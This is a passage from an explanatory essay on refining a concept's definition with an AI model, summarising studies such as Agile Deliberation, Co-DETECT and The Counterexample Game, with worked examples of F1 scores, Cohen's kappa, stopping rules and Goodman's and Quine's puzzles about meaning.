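Research on human labellers also supports asking for reasons. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues) cites earlier work in which exchanging verbal justifications led to more accurate answers than combining people's separate votes. Repeating a question can catch an occasional slip, but if the definition has a gap, the person may give the same verdict three times without anyone learning why.

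### Locating the difference

If the definition has a gap, the next step is to find which part of the concept it leaves open. In *Alignment Games*, the framework built around the client who wants a poster to appeal to a five-year-old, Subramonyam and colleagues describe each side's interpretation of a request as a "frame" with several components, and the two sides can differ in any of them. The poster advertises a science camp, and the two sides could interpret the request differently in the following ways.

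| Component | How client and system could differ | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (which features matter) | The client cares about the amount of text, while the system considers only colour, lettering and pictures | Add the amount of text to the list |
| Values (what those features should be like) | Both consider the pictures, but the client wants bold shapes and the system chooses cartoons | Show a poster with the right kind of picture |
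| Relations (how features depend on each other) | The client expects line spacing to grow with the lettering, but the system enlarges only the letters | State that one should follow the other |
| Constraints (what is required or ruled out) | The client needs the science to be accurate, but the system draws whatever looks fun | State the requirement |
| Priorities (what matters most) | Both want the poster to be readable and original, but only the client puts readability first | Rank the two |

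A frame can also include a broader idea of what the poster is. If the system is treating it as a birthday invitation and the client wants something closer to a children's museum display, telling the system to think of a museum would be quicker than correcting the colours and pictures one by one.

These components also apply to food. A shopper and a model may disagree about whether sugar matters at all (an attribute), how much is too much (a value), or whether plenty of fibre makes up for it (a priority). The FDA's exemption for the fat in seafood and nuts is a relation, because how much the fat matters depends on the food it comes from.

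Subramonyam and colleagues list three groups of "alignment moves", 34 in all, for finding and repairing differences in interpretation. Some change the information available to the other party, such as telling the system that children will see a poster from across a school hallway, or showing it a counterexample. Others change how the other party reasons, for instance by asking the system to imagine a five-year-old in that hallway or to split "typography" into size, weight and spacing. The rest revise the interpretation directly by adding an attribute, setting a value or changing a priority.

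The right move depends on how much the client knows about the problem. If she knows only that the poster feels "too childish", it would help her to investigate first, perhaps by comparing two versions that differ only in the amount of text. Once she knows the cause, she can make a more specific correction. Subramonyam and colleagues also warn of "collateral change", in which a correction fixes the intended problem but spoils something that was already right, so the client needs to recheck the parts she was happy with after each correction.

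Subramonyam and colleagues consider the two sides sufficiently aligned when their remaining differences in interpretation no longer matter for the task. A small disagreement about a safety requirement may matter much more than a large one about what "playful" brings to mind. An agreement that is sufficient for one task can also be insufficient for another. A model that orders a shopper's groceries does not need information about whether she thinks oysters are healthy if she never buys them, but it would need that information to plan her meals at a seafood restaurant.

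*Alignment Games* presents a framework with examples, but Subramonyam and colleagues did not test whether the moves help people. They developed the framework from the research literature and over 200 hours of discussion, then used it to reinterpret problems that users had reported with three existing systems. One of these, an AI system that wrote quiz questions from textbook passages, had trouble identifying what to focus on. They suggest that it may have measured importance by how often a name appeared, while the teacher cared about causes and effects, but they say explicitly that this may not have been the real cause. The table works best as a checklist of places to look, especially for relations and priorities, which are easy to forget when writing a definition.

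### How moderators refine a definition

*Alignment Games* does not provide a way to find the cases that reveal a difference. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches for such cases among images. It is for people who start with only a vague idea of their concept and work it out as they go.

The researchers first studied how professional content moderators do this. They analysed 20 definitions that moderators had written for their work, along with the discussions behind them, and then held one-hour sessions with five moderators. Each moderator defined a new visual concept while thinking aloud, then answered questions about what had been difficult.

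The moderators began by *scoping*, which meant splitting a compound concept into simpler ones and listing what each included and excluded. For "before-and-after transformations for achievements", they separated the before-and-after layout from the idea of an achievement. For "beautiful images", they contrasted city parks with industrial factories. They then looked for images that the definition did not clearly include or exclude. For example, they reconsidered how to classify mixed scenes after seeing a photograph of an industrial site turned into a park.

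Scoping was usually straightforward, but finding borderline images was slow and often frustrating. Searches for similar images tended to return close matches that were not borderline. Language models could suggest searches, but the suggestions did not account for how messy real pictures are. Many of the borderline images were cropped, blurred or cluttered, or showed an object partly hidden behind another.

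### From a vague idea to a first definition

Agile Deliberation follows the same two stages. The person names a concept and can add a short description. A language model splits a compound concept into at most three simpler ones and suggests categories of images that each simpler concept might include or exclude. The person looks at sample images from each category and decides whether to include, exclude or drop the category.

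Wang and colleagues use "healthy food" as their running example. One starting definition includes prepared dishes such as salads, grain bowls and grilled fish with vegetables, and drinks such as smoothies and fresh juice. It excludes processed food such as pizza, mayonnaise and whipped cream. It also excludes raw ingredients and images where food is not the main subject, such as people shopping for groceries. An image fits the concept if it matches at least one included category and no excluded one.

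This rule can have consequences the person did not intend. It rejects a grilled chicken salad with a spoonful of mayonnaise, because the salad fits an included category and arguably an excluded one. Someone who eats that salad for lunch might well disagree. She approved the two categories separately and probably didn't think about a dish that belonged to both.

### Finding borderline images

The second stage is meant to find such cases. In each round, the system chooses a batch of images that all raise the same question about the definition.

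1. A language model writes searches for things the current definition may not settle, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing or sweet fruit juice. Each search returns roughly 50 to 100 images.
2. The program removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images by their visual features.
3. It picks a group that seems likely to teach it something and draws 25 images from it.
4. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, classifies each image. It then supposes that the person disagrees and describes, in one sentence, the ambiguity that could explain why. If no ambiguity is plausible, it leaves the description blank.
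5. The program selects at least five images with similar descriptions and shows them to the person.

A batch might consist of healthy dishes with creamy sauces. The person can compare them to work out how much sauce is too much, which would be hard to do from a single salad.

For step 3, Wang and colleagues borrow from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. She wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but she also has to try the others in case one is better. In the system, each group of images is a machine, and the payout is how useful the person's feedback on it has been. The program picks the group with the highest value of

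average usefulness so far + β × √(log t / n),

where t is the number of the current round, n is how often the group has come up, and β determines how much the program favours groups it has rarely tried. Suppose β is 1 and t is 10. A group that has come up five times with an average usefulness of 0.4 scores about 1.08. One that has come up once, with a usefulness of 0.2, scores about 1.72 and goes next.

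Wang and colleagues report a simpler weighted sum for their implementation. Half of a group's score comes from how often the person has corrected the model on the group's images, 30% from how often she has written a comment, 15% from how many of the images she has not seen, and 5% from how much her verdicts vary. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a group she has never seen can score at most 0.15. A group in which she has corrected the model on three out of ten images gets that much from the corrections alone. The program may therefore keep returning to a known problem and neglect one that nobody has found yet.

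*Agile Modeling*, a 2023 predecessor in which people trained an image classifier through rapid rounds of feedback, relied on uncertainty sampling, but this system does not. Wang and colleagues argue that the method suits vision-language models poorly because their confidence often doesn't match how ambiguous an image seems to people. Asking the model to explain how someone could disagree can reveal an ambiguity that its confidence score would not show, but only if the model can identify it, so an exception peculiar to one person might never come up.

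### Choosing the next definition

The person marks each image in the batch as in or out of scope, and the system shows her the model's verdict and reason. When they disagree, she adds a short explanation. For a creamy salad that the model accepted, she might write that it has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine. This is much more useful than a bare "no", which could lead the model to exclude all dressings.

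A language model expands her comments into full reasons and writes five revised definitions. One might exclude dishes covered in creamy sauce, while another excludes any dish in which sauce is a main ingredient. The program keeps the three that do best on the latest batch, then chooses the one that does best across all the images she has labelled. The two steps are meant to make the new definition reflect her latest comments without undoing earlier progress. She can also edit the chosen definition herself.

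To compare definitions, the program uses the F1 score. This combines *precision*, the share of accepted images that belong, and *recall*, the share of images that belong that the definition accepts. It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low, and it can be calculated as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Suppose she has labelled 20 images and 10 of them are in scope. Definition A accepts 8 of those 10 and wrongly accepts one other image. It therefore has 8 hits, 2 misses and 1 false alarm, and its F1 score is 16/19, or 0.84. Definition B accepts 9 of the 10 but wrongly accepts 4 others, so its score is 18/23, or 0.78, and the program chooses A.

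That choice assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because F1 counts them equally. If she were looking for images of something dangerous, she might prefer B, which misses only one. The choice also assumes that her labels are correct. B has three more false alarms than A, so B accepts at least three images that A rejects and she marked as out of scope. If one of those labels was wrong, B has 10 hits, 3 false alarms and 1 miss, which raises its score to 0.83. A then has 3 misses and its score drops to 0.80, so one wrong label out of 20 is enough to reverse the result. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among the 20 is about 88%.

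She could reduce this risk by rechecking the labels on the images where the leading definitions disagree. There will usually be only a few such images, and correcting the label on one raises one definition's score and lowers the other's.

A change of mind causes a different problem, because each round adds labels to the set without removing any. Suppose she accepts three creamy salads in the first round and decides in the fourth that creamy salads are unhealthy. A definition that rejects them now matches her concept, but the program counts those three rejections as errors. Unless she corrects the old labels, the scoring will favour the concept she has abandoned, which is a weakness in a system designed for people whose concepts change as they work.

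### Fitting the definition to the cases already seen

Even with correct labels, a definition may score high but fail on new images, because the program uses the same images to write the definitions and to choose between them. A definition that listed all 20 images with their verdicts would get a perfect score but be no help in judging another image.

Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates the score. Suppose five definitions would each classify 80% of all images correctly. On any 20 images, each has about a 21% chance of getting at least 18 right by luck. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 68%. The program would then pick a definition that appeared at least 90% accurate but was no better than the other four. Real candidates share most of their wording, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate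 it.

The labelled images are also unrepresentative, because the system chose them for being borderline. A revision could sort creamy salads perfectly but exclude plain yogurt, and the score would not change until a batch included yogurt. Adding a few ordinary foods to the labelled set would guard against this, but measuring how well a definition works requires held-out cases.

Fitting too closely is also a risk when people write definitions by hand. One participant in the study worried that edits "might overfit, making things worse in other images." Someone who adds an exception after every disagreement will end up with a list of past disagreements instead of a rule. Before adding an exception, she should be able to name another case that it would sort correctly and that she has not yet judged.

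### Results with users

Wang and colleagues tested Agile Deliberation in 18 sessions of about 90 minutes. They recruited nine people from their own organisation, none of whom had worked as a content moderator. Each participant used Agile Deliberation in one session and worked by hand in the other, with an image search engine and detailed instructions written by a model. Participants spent about 45 minutes on a definition, then labelled 200 held-out images as an answer key.

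Each participant defined a different concept in each session, because someone who has already worked out a concept cannot start afresh. The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", a category of clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. For comparison, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model with only the participant's initial description, and Modeling Collaborator, an earlier system that expands a description into detailed instructions without asking the person anything. The table gives average F1 scores.

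| Concept and method | Initial description only | Modeling Collaborator | Participant's definition | Change from initial description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | +11 points |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | +8 points |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +10 points |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −3 points |

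Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.5% over the initial description. This figure is in F1 points, where one point is 0.01, and the relative increase is over 20%. They give the average gain over Modeling Collaborator as 7.5% in one place and 7% in another, and the scores in the table differ by 7 points. The improvement is substantial, but an F1 score of 0.59 still leaves many errors.

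The improvement came from accepting fewer wrong images, but the refined definitions also missed more of the right ones. For paid to play, precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57 and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63. For healthy food, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. Wang and colleagues call the loss of recall minor, but a moderator might disagree, since the share of paid-to-play images missed rose from a fifth to more than a third.

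It is harder to say whether Agile Deliberation beats working by hand. The biggest difference is for the concept "healthy food", where participants who worked by hand started with an F1 score of 0.82 and those who used Agile Deliberation started with 0.48. The first group evidently had a concept close to the model's own. Because the starting scores differed, Wang and colleagues compare only the gains, but the group that started lower had more room to improve. For "paid to play", where the starting scores were closer, Agile Deliberation's advantage was 3 points, with only a handful of people in each group.

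Agile Deliberation had a clearer effect on participants, who reported less effort and less stress when using it. All nine preferred it. Participants who searched by hand tried 7.3 queries on average and often stuck to one kind of ambiguity. One kept looking for healthy food combined with fried food, such as a vegetable smoothie with fried chicken. Participants who used Agile Deliberation considered a wider range of questions, including what to do about high-carbohydrate meals and dishes still in preparation. But they did not find it noticeably easier to create a comprehensive definition, rating this at 4.11 on average, compared with 4.00 by hand.

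The answer key may also have favoured the participants' own definitions. They labelled the 200 images after spending 45 minutes on a definition, so anyone who had adopted a distinction suggested by the system would probably have applied it to those images too. Some of the measured agreement could have come from participants changing their views to match the model's. This is hard to avoid when a session is meant to help someone make up her mind, but collecting labels both before and after the session would at least show how much her judgments had changed.

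The researchers also tested the definitions on two Qwen models that had not been used to write them. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation's definitions raised the F1 score by 5 points on both models, while the handwritten ones left it unchanged on the smaller model and lowered it by 5 points on the larger. For "paid to play", the handwritten definitions raised the score more, by 15 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger, compared with 6 and 10 for Agile Deliberation's.

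Wang and colleagues suggest that Agile Deliberation produces more complex definitions, which a more capable model can use better. Alternatively, choosing definitions by how well Gemini applies them may favour wording that suits Gemini. Some revisions would then correct Gemini's misapplications instead of filling gaps in the concept. The groups are too small to decide between these explanations, but anyone who plans to use a definition with another model should test it on that model first.

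The study covered only two concepts. Because it did not test the parts of the system separately, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the borderline images and how much from the automatic rewriting. This matters to someone working with an ordinary chatbot, who can easily ask for five versions of a definition but may have no collection of images to search.

### Turning many edge cases into a few rules

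Agile Deliberation handles one batch at a time. *Co-DETECT* (2025) presents a tool that goes through a whole collection of texts and proposes a short list of additions to the definition. The tool is for researchers who need to label many texts, for example to find hate speech on social media, and who write their definition as a *codebook*, a set of instructions for labellers. The user supplies a rough codebook and 500 to 1,000 texts.

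1. GPT-4.1 labels every text and rates its own confidence. When its confidence is low, it explains what makes the text hard to classify and proposes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".
2. The program groups similar explanations, with 10 to 20 in each group. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, turns each group into more general rules.
3. DeepSeek-R1 merges rules that overlap, so that similar cases do not end up with different instructions.

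The user accepts, edits or rejects each rule, and GPT-4.1 labels the texts again with the new codebook. The developers found that groups of more than 20 cases could lead the model to make things up, while groups of fewer than five could produce rules that were too specific. Requiring a rule to cover a group of cases also helps avoid fitting the definition to a single text.

Ten people tried the tool for about 45 minutes each on texts from their own fields. Eight found it easy to navigate, and six agreed that it clearly identified relevant edge cases. Nine thought it might help them find cases they had not known about, but four worried that it was missing some. Half of the participants had co-written the paper, so the ratings may be generous, although they had not been familiar with the workflow beforehand. Three participants also sampled 41 texts from the groups and judged that the proposed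 descriptions fitted 33 of them, or about 80%.

The developers also tested whether the additions helped GPT-4.1 label texts from two existing collections. After one round, its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech and from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions. For positive emotions it rose from 0.03 to 0.33, mainly because the original codebook had led the model to overlook almost every emotion the codebook did not name. The tool can therefore repair a serious omission quickly, but the other two gains were small and all three final scores were low.

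*Co-DETECT* starts from the model's confidence, which Agile Deliberation avoids doing. If GPT-4.1 is confidently wrong about sarcastic posts, those posts will never enter a group and no rule will mention them. The developers warn that these rules may reinforce the model's biases, and they advise users to add only rules that an expert has checked. Labeling a few random texts as well would help, as it does with uncertainty sampling.

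Each rule the model proposes describes a kind of case and recommends a verdict, so a busy user may accept the verdict after thinking only about the description. For healthy food, a rule might be "when a drink is sweet only because of its fruit, count it as healthy". The definition did need a rule for such drinks, but the model chose the verdict. It would be safer to hide the verdict until the user has judged two or three such drinks herself. She should also check each new rule against those already in the codebook, because the tool only adds rules and a longer definition isn't necessarily better.

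## Deciding when to stop

A model asked for another counterexample will nearly always produce one, even if nothing is wrong with the definition, so the person asking needs a reason to stop other than running out of counterexamples. *The Counterexample Game*, in which Drucker and Mahowald had language models attack and repair definitions, shows what can happen when the process continues.

### Fifty rounds of attack and repair

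The study covered ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "weed" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One instance of a language model then described a realistic case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. The model revising the definition was instructed not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

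In the "mixed" chains, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the others, Claude Opus 4.5 handled every step. In half of the chains, the models received the full history of earlier counterexamples and repairs, while in the rest they received only the current definition. Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples were valid and rated the definitions from the mixed chains for accuracy and conciseness.

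| | Mixed chains | Opus 4.5 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Number and length | 120 chains of 50 rounds | 120 chains of 10 rounds |
| Valid counterexamples in the first round | 48% | 69% |
| Valid counterexamples later | 9% in the last round | 17–30% in rounds 6 to 10 |
| Valid overall, with history | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Valid overall, without history | 18.0% | 36.0% |

The rated accuracy of the definitions rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The definitions kept growing, from 11 words to 95 on average, and their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Access to the history made no useful difference.

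If 48% of counterexamples are valid, a person would have to read about two to find a valid one, and if only 9% are, about 11. Nobody discarded the invalid counterexamples for the models, so by the end more than nine in ten repairs responded to a problem that Opus itself judged not to exist. Such repairs make a definition longer without correcting anything. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models may also treat length as a sign of quality.

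Revising a good definition can bring similarly small gains. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, asked models to mark names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. On one collection of disease names, giving GPT-5 the guidelines that experts had written for human annotators raised its F1 score from 0.46 to 0.73. The model then studied its errors on ten abstracts and revised the guidelines, which raised the score on 100 other abstracts to 0.76. Across three collections and three models, revision typically added 0.01 to 0.03 to the score. It recovered names that the model had missed but also introduced new false alarms.

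### Who decides whether a counterexample is valid

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples from the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same cases, so the validity rates in the table are probably too high. The human raters judged only counterexamples, so they did not check the accuracy ratings.

Opus was much more reliable when it rejected a counterexample than when it accepted one. Drucker and Mahowald report that, of the five people's 300 verdicts, 96 rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted, while only 12 accepted one that Opus had rejected. These totals imply that a person agreed with about 47% of Opus's acceptances and 90% of its rejections. Someone short of time could let a model discard the counterexamples it considers invalid and check the rest herself. At these rates, she would read 40%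 fewer counterexamples and lose about one in eight of those she would have accepted.

The first definition of "game" was "an activity done for fun", and a model offered the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying himself. Opus and all five people accepted this, since poker is still a game. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this was not a game, and the fifth said only that it could plausibly be called one, but Opus accepted the counterexample, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. A person who deferred to Opus here would end up with a broader concept of a game than she started with.

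### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which two judges agree can be misleading. If both reject nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if they choose their few acceptances at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 10 | 5 |
| First judge rejects | 5 | 80 |

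They agree on 90 cases out of 100. But each accepts 15% and rejects 85%, so two unrelated judges with the same habits would both accept 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and both reject 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. They would agree on 74.5% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

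If the judges had instead each accepted half of the cases and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Correcting for chance agreement reverses the order of two pairs of raters in the study. One pair of human raters agreed on 78% of the counterexamples and had a kappa of 0.34. Opus and another rater agreed on only 72% but had a higher kappa, 0.46, because they would have agreed less often by chance.

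Kappa averaged 0.27 between pairs of experts (range 0.10 to 0.38) and 0.33 between Opus and individual experts (range 0.23 to 0.46). Between Opus and the experts' majority verdict, it was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.59). So Opus agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, even though it accepted far more counterexamples than they did.

Drucker and Mahowald conclude that these judgments contain a real signal, and agreement is above chance. But it is still low for trained experts, which makes it hard to say what the models should have converged on. Counterexamples tend to be hard cases, and the experts would presumably agree more about ordinary ones. Someone pinning down her own concept needs other people's agreement less, but she can measure her agreement with herself the same way, by judging 50 cases twice, a week apart. If her kappa is 0.6, it makes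 little sense to keep revising until the model reaches 0.9.

### Why a definition may not settle

A definition may keep changing because the attacker is weak and raises problems that do not exist. The repairs may also be adding an exception for each case and missing what the cases have in common, or the concept may have no sharp boundary. Drucker and Mahowald found signs of all three causes, but their chains cannot separate them cleanly.

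The differences between concepts suggest that more than chance was involved. Opus accepted 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" but only 12% for "mistake", and the differences were fairly consistent from chain to chain. But the acceptance rate did not reliably show whether a definition had settled. Opus accepted only 23% for "expert", yet the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a field came and went about four times per chain. It accepted 52% for "to forgive", even though giving up resentment was part of the concept in almost every chain. A person should therefore watch how much the definition changes as well as how many counterexamples succeed.

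In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as an example of a concept without a fixed boundary. He argued that games share no single feature and are related by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. He compared such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although none runs its whole length.

Four common features of games are rules, competition, skill and fun. Professional poker may lack fun, a snowball fight may lack rules, patience may lack competition, and bingo may lack skill. Any two of these games share two features, but no feature belongs to all four games. A definition that requires any one of the features will therefore exclude one of these games, and adding requirements can only make it narrower. "At least three of the four" would cover them all, so it is worth trying a rule of this form before concluding that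 no definition will work. Wittgenstein would not have expected the rule to fit every new game, because he thought nobody had drawn a boundary for the word. Others disagree, and Drucker and Mahowald cite Bernard Suits's 1978 defence of defining "game".

Wittgenstein does not consider the missing boundary a defect. He imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The other person can fairly object, "I didn't mean that sort of game", even if she hadn't thought of dice when she asked. By the same reasoning, a shopper's definition can be good enough to use before she has foreseen every strange food, because she can settle such cases when they come up.

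Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, puts more of the blame on the verdicts. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he argues that people judge cases with mental shortcuts that are usually right but sometimes wrong, so a definition that fits every verdict also fits the mistakes. One shortcut is to ignore small differences. A shopper may feel that an extra 0.1 grams of sugar can't turn a healthy yogurt into an unhealthy one. But enough of those steps lead from 2.5 grams to 25, so a definition that fits all of her verdicts and counts the 2.5-gram yogurt as healthy must count the 25-gram one as healthy too.

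Williamson recommends a simpler definition, even if it fits the verdicts less closely. A shopper has more authority over her own concept than a philosopher has over knowledge or causation, so she can't dismiss her verdicts as easily. But when the definition would need an exception for a single verdict, she should recheck that verdict before adding the exception.

Williamson also disagrees with Drucker and Mahowald about how well this method works for people. Drucker and Mahowald think that philosophers do produce better definitions over long periods, and cite the literature on causation. Williamson describes the same tradition as a series of ever more complicated definitions that never converge. If he is right, the models' failure may be due as much to the method as to the models. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same conditions, so their results cannot settle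 this.

### What a person could change

No person guided these chains, though one could have quickly dismissed the make-believe case, or rejected a clumsy repair and asked for another. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) tried a supervised version of the process on a different task. A model labelled students' conversations with a tutoring chatbot, a second model studied the errors and revised the labelling instructions, and a researcher reviewed each revision.

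Supervision did not prevent bad repairs. The first model had been treating requests for a proof as attempts to get the answer, so the second added a rule that "prove" indicates a wish to understand. The first model then labeled "prove 2+2=4 for me" as a wish to understand, and its agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.71. The researchers restored the earlier version. In Drucker and Mahowald's chains, by contrast, each repair, however bad, became the starting point for the next attack.

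No one seems to have published a repeat of The Counterexample Game with newer models. Stronger models might keep finding valid counterexamples for longer. Opus 4.5 did so compared with the mixed group, although mixing models may itself have hurt that group's results. The exact point of diminishing returns could therefore move, and a person should look for it in her own work instead of stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

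### Signs that it is time to stop

One sign that it is time to stop can be checked without asking the person for more answers. In *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014) studied programs that learn to classify text from examples that people label. After each round of labelling, the new version of the program classifies the same fixed set of examples. Labelling stops when successive versions almost always agree, defined as an average kappa of at least 0.99 over the last three comparisons. Across 11 tasks, such as recognising spam, this happened after an average of 2,152 labels. Training on everything took 28,509 labels and gave about the same F1 score, 0.81 compared with 0.82.

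A shopper could keep a list of 200 assorted foods and have the model classify them under each new definition. If about half are healthy, requiring a kappa of 0.99 between versions allows only one changed verdict. This may be too strict for a language model, which can give different answers when run twice with the same definition. Running one definition twice would show how many changes to expect from noise. The test also won't detect a mistake that every version makes, such as accepting sweetened cereal as healthy.

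How often the person corrects the model is another sign that is easy to track. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which an annotator corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents over nine rounds. The share of words that needed correcting levelled off after the fourth round, as did the program's measured accuracy. The annotator noticed this only afterwards, but the paper recommends tracking the correction rate in projects that lack the resources to make an answer key. The rate is a useful guide only if the cases stay about equally hard. A system that searches for ever more difficult borderline cases may need just as many corrections even as the definition improves. The rate can also fall because the person is tired and has started agreeing with the model.

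If she has labelled cases to score against, she can stop when the score no longer improves. Kim and colleagues stopped as soon as a revision brought no gain, which took between one and five rounds, and discarded that revision. They warn that scores on ten documents are unstable, so a revision that scores badly by chance could end the work too early. Chen and colleagues suggest stopping after two consecutive rounds in which kappa changes by less than 0.02. In one of their unsupervised runs, kappa reached 0.93 at version 7, then went to 0.92, 0.93 and 0.91. Their rule would have ended that run at version 9. The person should then choose the best version, which may not be the last.

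An overall score can hide progress on one part of a concept. In the supervised experiment, 21 versions raised the overall kappa only from 0.77 to 0.78. But version 8 captured an unwritten practice of the human coders, who counted "I don't know" as a sign that a student was still engaged. That change alone raised kappa for the relevant label by 0.09. Before stopping, a person should check whether the remaining disagreements share a cause, even if the overall score has barely moved.

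She can also ask for ten new challenges and count how many she accepts. If half of all challenges were still valid, the chance of getting ten invalid ones in a row would be about one in a thousand. If only 9% were valid, the chance would be about 39%. So ten invalid challenges in a row are good evidence that the easy mistakes are gone, as long as the attacker is good at finding mistakes. A different model, or a friend who disagrees with her about food, would be a useful second attacker.

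### Undecided cases and splitting the concept

Some cases should stay undecided. If a shopper has reconsidered the reasons for and against including a fruit smoothie and is still unsure, adding another clause to the definition will only hide her doubt. She can list smoothies as undecided and tell the model what to do with them, such as asking her or leaving them off the shopping list. If her task never depends on smoothies, she doesn't need to decide.

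Undecided cases should not count towards the definition's score, because forcing a verdict on them would mostly add noise. The person defining the concept should still record their number, since a definition could get a perfect score by leaving every difficult case undecided.

Sometimes a task requires an exact boundary anyway. A yogurt carton either carries the word "healthy" or it doesn't, so the FDA had to choose a sugar limit. *Philosophical Investigations* allows anyone to draw a boundary "for a special purpose". A shopper who sets a sugar limit should record that she chose it, so that neither she nor the model later treats a yogurt just above it as a counterexample.

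When the undecided cases have something in common, the word may cover two concepts. A typical sign is that she wants to answer "in one sense yes, in another no". For example, she might reject a sugary sports drink at her desk but accept it three hours into a bicycle ride. She could then define "healthy for everyday eating" and "suitable during hard exercise" separately instead of adding exceptions for exercise. The split has worked if she can judge the troublesome cases quickly and each new definition is shorter than the original. The requirement that came and went in the definitions of "expert" may point to a similar split, between people who understand a field's principles and people who are just good at the work, though Drucker and Mahowald did not test this.

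The ambiguity may instead be in the definition's wording. One definition of "to accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition already covered it. The fifth pointed out that the definition has two readings. It could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying that the thing is wrong. The mother may be doing the first, but she is not doing the second. Choosing one reading would settle what the definition covers, and the raters could then ask whether she is accusing the child.

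It can also help to split a case into parts and judge each one separately. Chen and colleagues found that 38% of their model's errors were on conversations that fell between two categories, where the human coders had also disagreed. They suggest allowing more than one label for these. Another 22% were on conversations in which the student's aim changed partway through, so no single label could be right, and here they suggest labelling each turn separately. Similarly, if the shopper is unsure whether a packed lunch of lentil salad and a chocolate bar is "healthy", she can judge the salad and the chocolate separately without changing her definition.

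## Testing whether the AI applies the same concept

Suppose a shopper has finished defining healthy food, and she and the model agree on all 40 foods she has judged. They could still disagree about the next one, because two concepts that match on every case judged so far can differ on all the others. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Willard Van Orman Quine gave the best-known arguments of this kind.

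### Grue and gavagai

Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second predicts that emeralds first observed after t will be blue.

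Whether "grue" seems artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts with. It seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" artificial, because they would have to define it as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise.

A less exotic version could easily happen with food. If all 40 of the shopper's foods came from a supermarket, the model's concept might be "low in added sugar if a supermarket sells it, low in fat if a restaurant does". The model would agree with her on all 40 foods, then recommend a sugary, low-fat sorbet for dessert at a restaurant.

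In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist working with people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also refer to an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because a rabbit is never present without its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and a different translation of "same" could make the answers fit a different meaning of "gavagai".

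This is partly harmless for sorting cases, since "rabbit" and "rabbit part" apply to the same scenes. It causes problems when the word is used for another purpose. The shopper and the model may agree that lentils are healthy while she is thinking of a meal and the model is classifying an ingredient. The difference becomes apparent when the model plans a dinner of lentils fried in half a cup of butter.

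### Whether models generalise as people do

People learn words from a few examples, and the usual explanation is that they generalise in the same way. They don't take "green" to mean "grue" because they find the same things similar and tend to make the same predictions. This explains why the alternative meanings Goodman and Quine described rarely cause misunderstandings between people, though it doesn't refute their arguments.

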